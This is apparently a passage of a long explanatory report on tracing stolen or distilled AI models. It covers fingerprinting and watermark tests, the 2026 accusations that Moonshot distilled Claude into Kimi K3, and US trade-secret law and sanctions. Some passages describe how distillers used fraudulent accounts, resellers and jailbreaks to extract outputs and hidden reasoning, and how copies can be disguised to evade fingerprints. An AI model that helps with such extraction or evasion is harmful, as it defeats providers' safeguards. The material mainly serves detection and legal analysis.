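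*One Token Is Enough* (2026) applied a similar idea to 165 models that companies offer online, using the distribution of each model's single-token answers as its fingerprint. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from one model typically are to each other. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, the method wrongly matched 7.3% of unrelated pairs and missed 7.3% of related ones. An independent model compared with 164 others would produce about 12 false matches on average, so a moderately close match found by searching a large collection is weak evidence that two models are related. The Palmyra match was much closer than that threshold requires.

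### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model derives from another by using the order of the original model's training data, which normally only its developer has. Models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If a suspect model predicts the owner's later examples better than the earlier ones, it probably descends from the owner's training run.

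Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so an independently trained model should not favour the later examples, even if its maker used exactly the same documents. The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it detectable. Across 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 is about the size of an ordinary chance fluctuation. Across a million, the same correlation is ten times the size of an ordinary fluctuation, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

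The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was about one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. They also found strong evidence that the documentation for one popular Pythia model names the wrong version of its training data.

The test works even if the suspect model returns only text, without token probabilities. It can also use text that has already been published, but the version that takes less compute needs several hundred thousand tokens. The owner must have kept the training data in its original order and be willing to show some of it to an independent expert. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a harmless part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A court would presumably also want proof that the owner recorded the order before the dispute began.

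### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also plant a fingerprint, for example by training the model to give a secret reply to a strange prompt. If a suspect model gives the same reply, coincidence is very unlikely. The owner needs only a few queries to run the test, but must have planted the fingerprint before the theft and may have to reveal it in court, after which a thief can look for it. Depositing the prompt and reply with a third party beforehand would also help, because an owner could otherwise search a rival's model for an odd reply and claim to have planted it.

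Early schemes varied greatly in durability. *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning completely erased Chain&Hash and made Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable. *DNF* (2026) found that Instructional Fingerprinting survived every time. The fine-tuning differed in data and amount, which may explain the disagreement. Both papers compared older schemes with their own, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

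*ForgetMark* (2026) fingerprints a model by training it to forget chosen facts, so that the gaps in its knowledge identify it. The fingerprint survived moderate fine-tuning.

### The newest tests

Several groups reported nearly perfect results in 2026. Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM*, compared weights directly and correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs in less than 30 seconds. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used the internal patterns behind a model's refusals to identify the right family for all 76 derived models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) separated related from unrelated models using only a mathematical summary of certain weights.

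These samples are small for a test used to accuse someone. A test that wrongly flags none of 90 unrelated pairs could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Also, most of the related models were ordinary derivatives whose makers had not tried to hide their origin.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) links a model to its random starting weights. It finds that an untrained model already has strong preferences for particular tokens, which depend on those weights, and that traces of these preferences persist through training. The paper's method, SeedPrint, can tell apart two models that differ only in their starting weights, so it addresses the objection that similar training might explain a match.

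*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a public tool built in response to disputes such as Pangu's. It is designed on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed copy. The tool reads a sample of a model's weights, combines four kinds of evidence and gives no verdict when they are inconclusive. It also shows how unrelated models score, because people had argued for days over the figure of 0.927 without that comparison. In tests on 15 real models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and it made no false accusations in 107 difficult comparisons.

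*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses cases where a suspect model has several possible relatives. Its method returns a set of models that contains all the true relatives at a chosen confidence level, which is more cautious than picking the closest match.

### Further training and deliberate disguise

Ordinary fine-tuning rarely hides a model's origin from tests that examine its weights. Zhu and colleagues could still tell that Llemma, a mathematics model, came from Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of additional training, more than a third of what Meta had used to train Llama 2. Traces of the order of a model's training data can last even longer. Kuditipudi and colleagues found them in an OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, though they needed 256 million tokens of queries.

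A model's answers can change faster than its weights. *One Token Is Enough* found that a model Nvidia openly derived from Llama 3.3 answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), extensive further training and the removal of whole parts of a model can also change its weights enough to weaken tests based on them.

Copies are harder to detect when the thief deliberately disguises them, a case Nikolić and colleagues excluded from their study. Zhu and colleagues simulated a fairly determined thief by retraining individual layers of a copied model from scratch, and their second test still detected the copy each time. But Bin Adil and Aamir note that attackers have defeated fingerprints that researchers had believed robust, and they do not claim that their tool would catch every copy.

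Disguising a stolen model can degrade it. In the training-order study, the three models that came closest to escaping detection had also become much worse at predicting text. A thief who has to retrain most of a model also loses much of what the theft saved. Still, a negative result does not clear a suspect, especially one that had the time and computing power to alter the model.

### What a match leaves open

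In the invented case of Larkspur and Tern, a strong match could have made Larkspur's claim against Tern strong enough to win. Without a match, the probability that Tern had acquired and used Larkspur's weights was 42%, too low for a civil suit. Suppose Larkspur runs a test that detects 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of independent models. A match is then 90 times as likely if Tern used the weights than if it didn't, which raises the probability to over 98%. The match would add almost nothing to the case against Owen, the engineer, because it would not show whether he or someone else with his password had copied the file.

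Most of these tests also cannot show which of two related models came from the other, or whether both came from a third. Two companies that each fine-tuned Llama 2, for example, will have related models even though neither took anything from the other. The owner needs dated records to show that its own model came first.

A match is weak evidence of when the copying happened. The suspect model's maker must have obtained the weights after the owner produced them and before the suspect model appeared, but those dates may be a year or more apart. If the weights leaked in the meantime, the maker may have downloaded them from a public website and had no contact with the thief.

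A test also cannot show whether the maker had permission. Meta's licence let companies build on Llama 2, within limits, so Miqu's extremely low p-value is not evidence that Mistral did anything wrong. Alibaba released Qwen-2.5 14B under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell the model, provided they keep certain notices. If Huawei did start from Qwen, it was allowed to, and its offence would have been omitting the notices and saying that it had trained the model from scratch.

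## Kimi K3: copying through a model's outputs

Comparing two models' weights won't reveal whether one was distilled from the other, because the student model learns only from the teacher's answers and starts from its own random weights. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of using distillation to build its new model, Kimi K3. The alleged teacher was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched only five weeks before K3 appeared.

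American companies and officials made similar accusations against other Chinese laboratories that year. They published little of their evidence, and some of the details they published don't fit the dates.

### The accusations

Anthropic published the first detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. It accused three laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

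| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of the total | Main targets | What Anthropic matched the accounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies | Specific researchers at the company |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | Public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding, tool use | The company's infrastructure and public product plans |

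Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It outlined how it made them and published one approximate prompt, but no account records or traffic logs, so outsiders can't check the matches.

OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' committee on China the same month. NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models* reports that an internal OpenAI review suggested accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routing services to hide where their requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers. Readers had to rely on OpenAI's summary of its own review.

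On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" distillation. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbroke models (tricked them into ignoring their restrictions) to expose proprietary information, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. Kratsios said the government had information to support the charge. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* observed that the public debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies that said they were victims.

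PYMNTS's *US Threatens Sanctions on China Over Alleged AI Model Theft* reported that Anthropic in June accused operators connected to Alibaba of another 28.8 million interactions with Claude. That is more than Anthropic had attributed to all three laboratories combined in February.

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. About a week later Kratsios, citing information held by the US government, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models and could switch between several ways of accessing them through it. He also alleged that the company had acquired servers with export-controlled Nvidia chips and used such chips in Thailand. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that OpenAI co-founder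 Greg Brockman, who had little reason to defend a Chinese rival, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

NSA, CISA and FBI published the longest official account in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed which American models each had allegedly used. They asserted that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. In their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, they did not explain how they traced the requests or how they knew what happened to the answers.

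These accusations may not be independent. If the government was mostly repeating what Anthropic and OpenAI had told it, the official statements add little to the companies' own. The allegation about an internal platform suggests a separate source, since a provider sees the requests it receives but not the software that sends them. That source could have been an informant or an intercept, but a company could also have guessed from the traffic that the platform existed.

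### How providers trace accounts to a company

A provider has to establish that someone is collecting training data, that a group of accounts belongs to one operator, and that the operator works for a particular laboratory. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sorts the available evidence into four kinds: prompt content, the identity behind an account, the network the account connects from, and the account's behaviour over time.

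Each prompt usually looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning, a request any office worker might make. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also found accounts that shared payment methods and whose traffic rose and fell together, as if a program were dividing the work among them.

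According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the government's advisory adds several warning signs, including nonstop use, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and sudden changes in an account's identifying details. Most of these signs have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
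|---|---|---|
| Thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill | Someone is collecting training data | A business running its product on Claude |
| No idle periods | A program is sending the requests | An ordinary automated service |
| Accounts with the same payment card and timing | One operator controls them | A reseller with many customers |
| A switch to the newest model within a day | The operator wants its latest abilities | A developer who always uses the best model |
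| Details that match a laboratory's staff | The laboratory is the customer | Staff using Claude for their own programming |

Together, the signs rule out many of these explanations. An ordinary business doesn't need hundreds of accounts in different names, and a reseller's customers wouldn't normally all ask for the same narrow skill. But resellers make the last step much harder. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there go through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and services and hide the customer's identity. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If that network served one of the three laboratories, most of the 24,000 accounts may have belonged to a reseller.

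MiniMax is Anthropic's strongest case. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic launched a new model, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A laboratory gathering data would behave this way, but the shift doesn't show how much of the data ended up in the finished model.

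A provider can see which outputs someone collected, but not how they used them. NSA, CISA and FBI said MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review MiniMax's own software. Using a rival's tool for programming is different from training on its answers, even if the same office does both. Anthropic counted only exchanges it judged to be distillation, but didn't say how often its classifiers make mistakes.

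No single company sees all the traffic, either. For instance, customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share their requests with the companies that make the models. Rivals could pool their records, but according to Just Security, uncertainty about antitrust law has limited how much they share.

### Testing the finished model

Investigators can also look for traces of the teacher model in the student model. The most popular evidence against K3 was a screenshot of one of its responses identifying it as Claude.

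*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this more carefully. On 17 July the researchers asked K3 ten times what it was, with no other instructions, and it answered "Claude" four times. With only ten trials, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 17% to 69%. When they repeated the test on 20 July, K3 identified itself correctly every time. They suspected Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

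Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research ran a larger set of tests. When he supplied the opening words of a reply, K3 completed it with a version name for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, that included a date. Real Claude models do not give such names when describing themselves. His comparison models from Alibaba and OpenAI never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each. But most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one phrasing of the question.

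A model can learn to call itself Claude without being distilled from Claude, because the web contains many conversations with Claude. DeepSeek's V3 used to call itself ChatGPT. A careful distiller would replace "Claude" with "Kimi" in its training data, so a model that never calls itself Claude could still have been distilled from it.

Style is harder to remove from training data than a name, but the stylistic evidence that K3 learned from Claude is weaker. In the LessWrong study's honesty tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began 88% of its answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11% for K3. K3's use of dashes was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 than to Claude's. Telling K3 that it was Claude barely changed its style or behaviour, so it doesn't seem to have a separate Claude persona that a prompt can bring out. Claude's answers may have shaped K3's default style,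 or K3 may have learned from several companies' models.

Comparing models' abilities doesn't settle whether one was distilled from another. Chinese models tend to come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that this could be because their makers distilled those skills from American models, or because they focused their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

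### Watermarks

A provider can get better evidence by marking its outputs in advance. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the possible next tokens is "green" and which is "red". The model is adjusted to pick green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

A student trained on enough of this text also comes to favor green tokens. Suppose an investigator collects 10,000 tokens from a suspect model. An unrelated model should produce about 5,000 green tokens, with a typical chance fluctuation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50. A count of 5,250 would be above the average by five times that fluctuation, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tries. The investigator must count each repeated phrase only once, because repetitions are not independent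 evidence. Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta found in 2024 that a test of this kind could detect watermarked text when it made up only 5% of a student's training data.

The mark shows that the provider's text reached the student, but not how. The student's maker might have collected the text from public web pages or distilled another model that had been trained on the teacher's outputs. A provider could narrow this down by giving a distinctive mark only to accounts it already suspects. NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtly altering replies to suspected distillers to make them less useful. If one of those alterations later turned up in K3 and had never appeared anywhere else, it would connect the accounts to the model, a link that Anthropic's traffic records lack.

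US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to say the government had such evidence. While threatening sanctions on 21 July, he told Fox Business that "we are finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, MeriTalk reported. He named no company and gave no technical evidence, according to *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft*.

He was probably using "watermarks" loosely, because he spoke five days after K3's release, when people were sharing screenshots of outputs that identified the model as Claude. He may instead have meant alterations that a provider had planted, or real statistical watermarks. The latter are technically possible for at least one American company, since Google said in 2024 that it had begun marking text from its Gemini app. A real watermark would be much stronger evidence than anything made public, and the government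 could let an independent expert confirm it without publishing the key.

### Could Fable 5 have produced K3?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had at most 37 days to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. Fable was unavailable for part of that time because of a suspension that ended in July.

That is far too little time to build a model of K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, gives the model's reported training cutoff as early 2026. The cutoff is the date of the newest material in a model's main training data, so Moonshot had probably finished assembling that data, and perhaps most of the training, before Fable existed.

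The period is long enough for fine-tuning, which comes later and needs far less data. CNAS cites an estimate that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. It also cites an estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, its reasoning model, on examples totaling 6.4 billion tokens. To collect that many tokens from Fable, Moonshot would have needed about 260,000 to 680,000 exchanges. A network of 20,000 accounts could do that in two weeks if each account made one to three requests a day. Fine-tuning on that amount of text could take days rather than months, and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours suggests that a laboratory with the accounts already in place could start almost immediately.

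So the dates are compatible with Moonshot having used some Fable data, but not with K3 being mostly a copy of Fable. thezvi thinks that distillation from Claude, probably including Fable, clearly contributed to K3's performance but explains nowhere near all of it, and notes that K3's preliminary score on a broad index of capabilities fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That performance doesn't require a dramatic explanation, whereas a sudden jump would have been better evidence of a new shortcut.

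Other researchers doubted the charge more broadly, citing the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot says changes to the model's architecture and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Moonshot couldn't have copied an architecture from Fable's answers, because they don't show how Fable works inside.

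One clue points to Fable specifically. Fable refused many hacking tasks, and some users found K3 surprisingly poor at hacking for a model so good at ordinary programming. A model trained on Fable's answers might have this gap. But one user quoted by thezvi had seen the same weakness in every open-weight model, presumably including those released before Fable. The version name that Greenblatt found belongs to Opus 4.5, which fits Anthropic's February accusation better than Kratsios' July one.

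The evidence suggests that Moonshot probably trained on Claude's outputs at some point. The claim about Fable is plausible, but no published evidence distinguishes it from the use of earlier Claude models. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot promised to release K3's weights by 27 July. Published weights let researchers repeat tests like Greenblatt's on a fixed version of a model, which its maker cannot change between tests.

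### Impossible dates in the advisory

The September advisory has a more obvious problem with dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

| Models on the agencies' list | When they came out | Before R1? | By mid-2025? |
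|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, two Gemini 2.5 previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Roughly |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August and September 2025 | No | No |

The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names. They probably refer to versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, which would also be too late for R1.

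The agencies most likely used "R1" and "V3" to refer to whole families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 that August and V3.2 later in the year. The list would then make sense for the later versions, but the period should have ended in late 2025. The entry on MiniMax supports this reading. The agencies said that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025, a month before Gemini 3 Pro. They may have meant M2.1, an update that MiniMax released in December.

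Alternatively, the agencies may have carelessly combined a list of models that DeepSeek's staff had used with a separate finding that DeepSeek trained on American models' outputs. Their list for Moonshot also shows signs of hasty compilation. It includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which is a nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on, so distilling it would not have required deception.

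These mistakes don't clear DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported distillation by the company months earlier, and a wrong date is not evidence that the distillation didn't happen. But the mistakes do weaken the claim about the original R1, because only two models on the list were certainly available in time, and neither is OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model in late 2024. Release dates are also easy to look up, so if the agencies got several wrong, readers have less reason to trust the details they can't check, such as the amount of Fable data in K3.

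The agencies' judgment that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work needs more support too. They inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies wanted the data but don't show how much it helped them. Toner, who testified to the Senate in April, saw strong evidence of distillation but thought it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so quickly.

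### China's replies and its published research

Beijing has called such accusations groundless, but its officials were less categorical in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that collecting a model's outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. Their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in a Reuters investigation that The Straits Times carried in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

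The companies have generally said less. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's letter, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their outputs for training.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show Chinese researchers openly describing how they trained on American models:

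- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

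This evidence is in some ways better than the American government's, because anyone can read the papers and the researchers had no reason to invent the method. It shows that Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models and that at least some of their researchers saw no need to hide it. But a few thousand published examples are very different from 13 million exchanges through false accounts and don't prove that the larger campaigns took place.

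The documents also help assess the agencies' claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Eight Chinese agencies published an industrial policy in January that supports distillation, and Shanghai and Shenzhen encourage methods that need less computing power. None of the government documents contains an instruction to distil American models. Beijing evidently knew that its companies practised distillation and approved of it in general, but that doesn't show that it knew about the false accounts.

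### Is it illegal?

Distillation itself is legal, and providers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The legal question is whether a company may use accounts obtained by deception to distil a competitor's model when the competitor has forbidden it. American law offers several possible claims, each with a weakness.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from training competing models on their outputs, and Toner described the February campaigns as contractual violations. But a laboratory that bought access from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms, and the provider would then have to argue that the laboratory induced the reseller to break them. Copyright law may also block the claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, which had copied public posts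 by X's users, partly because X was using its terms to control material in which it owned no copyright. OpenAI could face a similar objection because it assigns the rights in its models' answers to the customer.

Wire fraud seems to fit a distiller that uses accounts in false names, but prosecutors would have to prove that it obtained "money or property", and courts haven't settled whether a model's answers qualify. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who uses an important lie to obtain a contract can be guilty of wire fraud without intending to cause a financial loss. A distiller therefore couldn't avoid conviction just by showing that it had paid for every token.

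Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether the user had permission to access the computer. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that the Act does not cover someone who is entitled to see information but misuses it. That probably protects a customer with a genuine account who merely trains on the model's answers. A company that returns under a new name after the provider has banned it is at greater risk of liability. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that the company Power Ventures violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it.

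Trade secret law raises the hardest question, because it permits reverse engineering but forbids misrepresentation. The distiller argues that asking a product questions and studying its answers is reverse engineering. Someone who buys a lock under a false name and takes it apart has lied about his identity, but he has still learned the design by examining the lock.

The provider can reply that the deception got the distiller past the measures protecting the secret. The statute gives this reply some support. It excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition" from improper means, and "other lawful" implies that the reverse engineering must itself be lawful.

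The closest precedent is probably *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor used a program to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. Although anyone could look up a quote, the Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many by automated means could be improper, because together they made up a large part of a secret database. A provider could similarly argue that ten million answers from Claude reveal much of what makes it valuable, even though one answer reveals nothing.

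But Compulife had an actual database, and the quotes were pieces of it. Claude generates its answers on request, so a provider would have to identify a secret that existed before the distiller asked. Toner suggests that distillation might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a rival recreate a company's training data. The secret could also be a model's hidden reasoning. Many American developers conceal the steps their models go through before answering, partly to stop competitors from training on them, and Anthropic said that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The claim is strongest here, because the provider keeps the reasoning secret even from paying customers. It is weaker against DeepSeek, which allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, because Claude might have produced a new explanation instead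 of the hidden one.

For ordinary answers, claims for breach of contract and fraud fit the facts better than claims for trade secret theft. In each case, most of the wrongdoing is the use of false accounts. An honest customer who did the same training in a country where Anthropic sells Claude would probably face at most a contract claim.

It is awkward for American laboratories to object to the training itself, because they trained their own models on books and web pages without asking most of the authors. Critics see little difference between that and what Moonshot did. One legal difference is that reading a public web page doesn't require a false name, but that doesn't affect whether the person who made the material should have a say in how others use it. After Anthropic's February report, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

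American companies have trained on one another's models too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Because both companies are in the United States, if OpenAI sued, a court could decide whether a provider can enforce a ban on training competing models without anyone having to trace accounts to a company in Beijing.

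## Operation Zero: sanctions for trade secret theft

Suing a company in Beijing achieves little if it has no property in the United States, so in July 2026 US officials threatened sanctions against the Chinese companies accused of distillation. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) already allowed the government to punish foreigners who profit from stolen trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026, in a case unrelated to AI or China.

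### Eight stolen exploits

An exploit is a technique or program that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A "zero-day" exploit uses a flaw that has no patch yet, so it is valuable to spies and criminals until the software's maker finds out. According to Lawfare, Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before becoming general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris that made zero-day exploits.

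Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole eight exploit components that Trenchant meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly advertises to customers including the Russian government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts that promised him payment for each sale and for technical support afterward. The deals were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he reportedly received $1.3 million. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

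Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of trade secret theft. On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery. Linwei Ding, whose employer's loss was much harder to value, received a prison sentence about one-seventh as long under the same statute.

The sanctions came on the day of the sentencing. The State Department used PAIPA to sanction Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix LLC (Operation Zero's legal name) and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury separately sanctioned Zelenyuk, Matrix and several associates under Executive Order 13694, an older order on cyber attacks. The Treasury said Operation Zero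 had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, MeriTalk reported.

Nobody had used PAIPA in its first three years, and Operation Zero was a straightforward first case. The thief had confessed, contracts and payments connected him to the buyer, and the buyer advertised its business, so officials did not have to infer a beneficiary from a similar product or a business plan. Sanctioning a Russian broker also did little diplomatic harm, since the United States had already sanctioned much of the Russian economy.

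### How PAIPA works

The president must send Congress a report at least once a year naming the foreigners to whom the law applies. Under U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), they fall into four groups:

- people and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of Americans' trade secrets
- those that gave significant financial, material or technological support to the theft
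- entities that a thief, beneficiary or supporter owns or controls, or that act on its behalf
- chief executives and board members of a company that stole, benefited or gave support

"Knowingly" includes cases where someone should have known, so a buyer can't avoid sanctions by not asking where the files came from. The act doesn't define "significant". It also requires that the theft contributed materially to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or is reasonably likely to cause one. Stolen hacking tools easily meet that requirement, but a stolen soft drink recipe probably wouldn't, even if the theft cost the owner billions.

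The act applies only to theft that happened on or after 5 January 2023, when it became law. Ding began copying Google's files before that date. The State Department's finding against his start-up, Zhisuan, refers only to theft from that date onwards, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Zhisuan did not yet exist when Ding made the uploads for which he was convicted, but it could have benefited from them.

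PAIPA doesn't cover Ding himself, because it applies only to foreign persons and counts permanent residents and anyone in the United States as US persons. Williams therefore also counts as a US person while he is in an American prison. In effect, the act targets buyers, backers and thieves who stay abroad.

The president must choose at least five of twelve sanctions to impose on a company. They include freezing its property, adding it to the Entity List, barring Americans from investing in it, cutting it off from large US bank loans, refusing to buy from it for the government, and denying visas to its officers. The minimum of five is less strict than it sounds because some of the sanctions overlap. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) shows that the Treasury blocked all the property of one of the funds run by MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that the government linked to Zhisuan, and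 prohibited all transactions with it except imports of goods. A separate limit on bank loans adds almost nothing to such a ban.

The act doesn't let the president choose among sanctions for individuals. He must freeze their property and bar them from the country, and executives are covered simply because of their position. The report to Congress must assess whether an executive took part in the theft or benefited from it, but the sanctions apply either way. This gives directors a strong reason to ask questions about a new product, but it is harsh on a director who asked and got a false answer. The president can waive any of the sanctions in the national interest if he tells Congress why. In October the government listed five organisations and no individuals.

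The MiraclePlus listing suggests that officials read "support" broadly. An affiliate agreed to invest in November 2023, months after the uploads for which Ding was convicted. An investment made after a theft can help someone exploit the stolen files, but not take them. If investing in a company built on stolen secrets counts as supporting the theft, venture capital firms face a much greater risk of sanctions than the act's wording implies. MiraclePlus, which denies investing, is trying to get the sanctions lifted through "candid communication", The Straits Times reported.

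### Other kinds of sanctions

President Obama issued Executive Order 13694 in 2015, and later presidents widened it. It covers hackers abroad who take trade secrets or other confidential business information for profit, and companies that knowingly receive secrets stolen by hacking. The harm must meet almost the same national security or economic test as PAIPA's. The European Union created its own cyber sanctions in 2019, and Britain set up a separate regime after leaving the EU.

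| Measure | Evidence needed | Who decides | Effect | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIPA | A presidential finding, with no stated standard of proof | The president, in practice through the State Department and Treasury | At least five sanctions for a company; frozen property and an entry ban for a person | None in the act; a listed party can ask for removal or sue in federal court |
| Executive Order 13694 | In practice, reason to believe the target meets the criteria | The Treasury, after consulting the State and Justice departments | Frozen property, no dealings with US persons, entry ban | Petition to the Treasury, then federal court, which usually defers |
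| Entity List | Reasonable cause, including a significant risk of future harm | A committee of government departments | Licence needed for US technology | Written request to the committee; very limited court review |
| EU cyber sanctions | Facts solid enough to satisfy a court, with reasons stated | All 27 member governments, unanimously | Frozen assets, no funds from the EU, travel ban | The EU's General Court, which can annul a listing |
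| UK cyber sanctions | Reasonable grounds to suspect involvement | A minister, normally the foreign secretary | Frozen assets, travel ban | Request to the minister, then the High Court |

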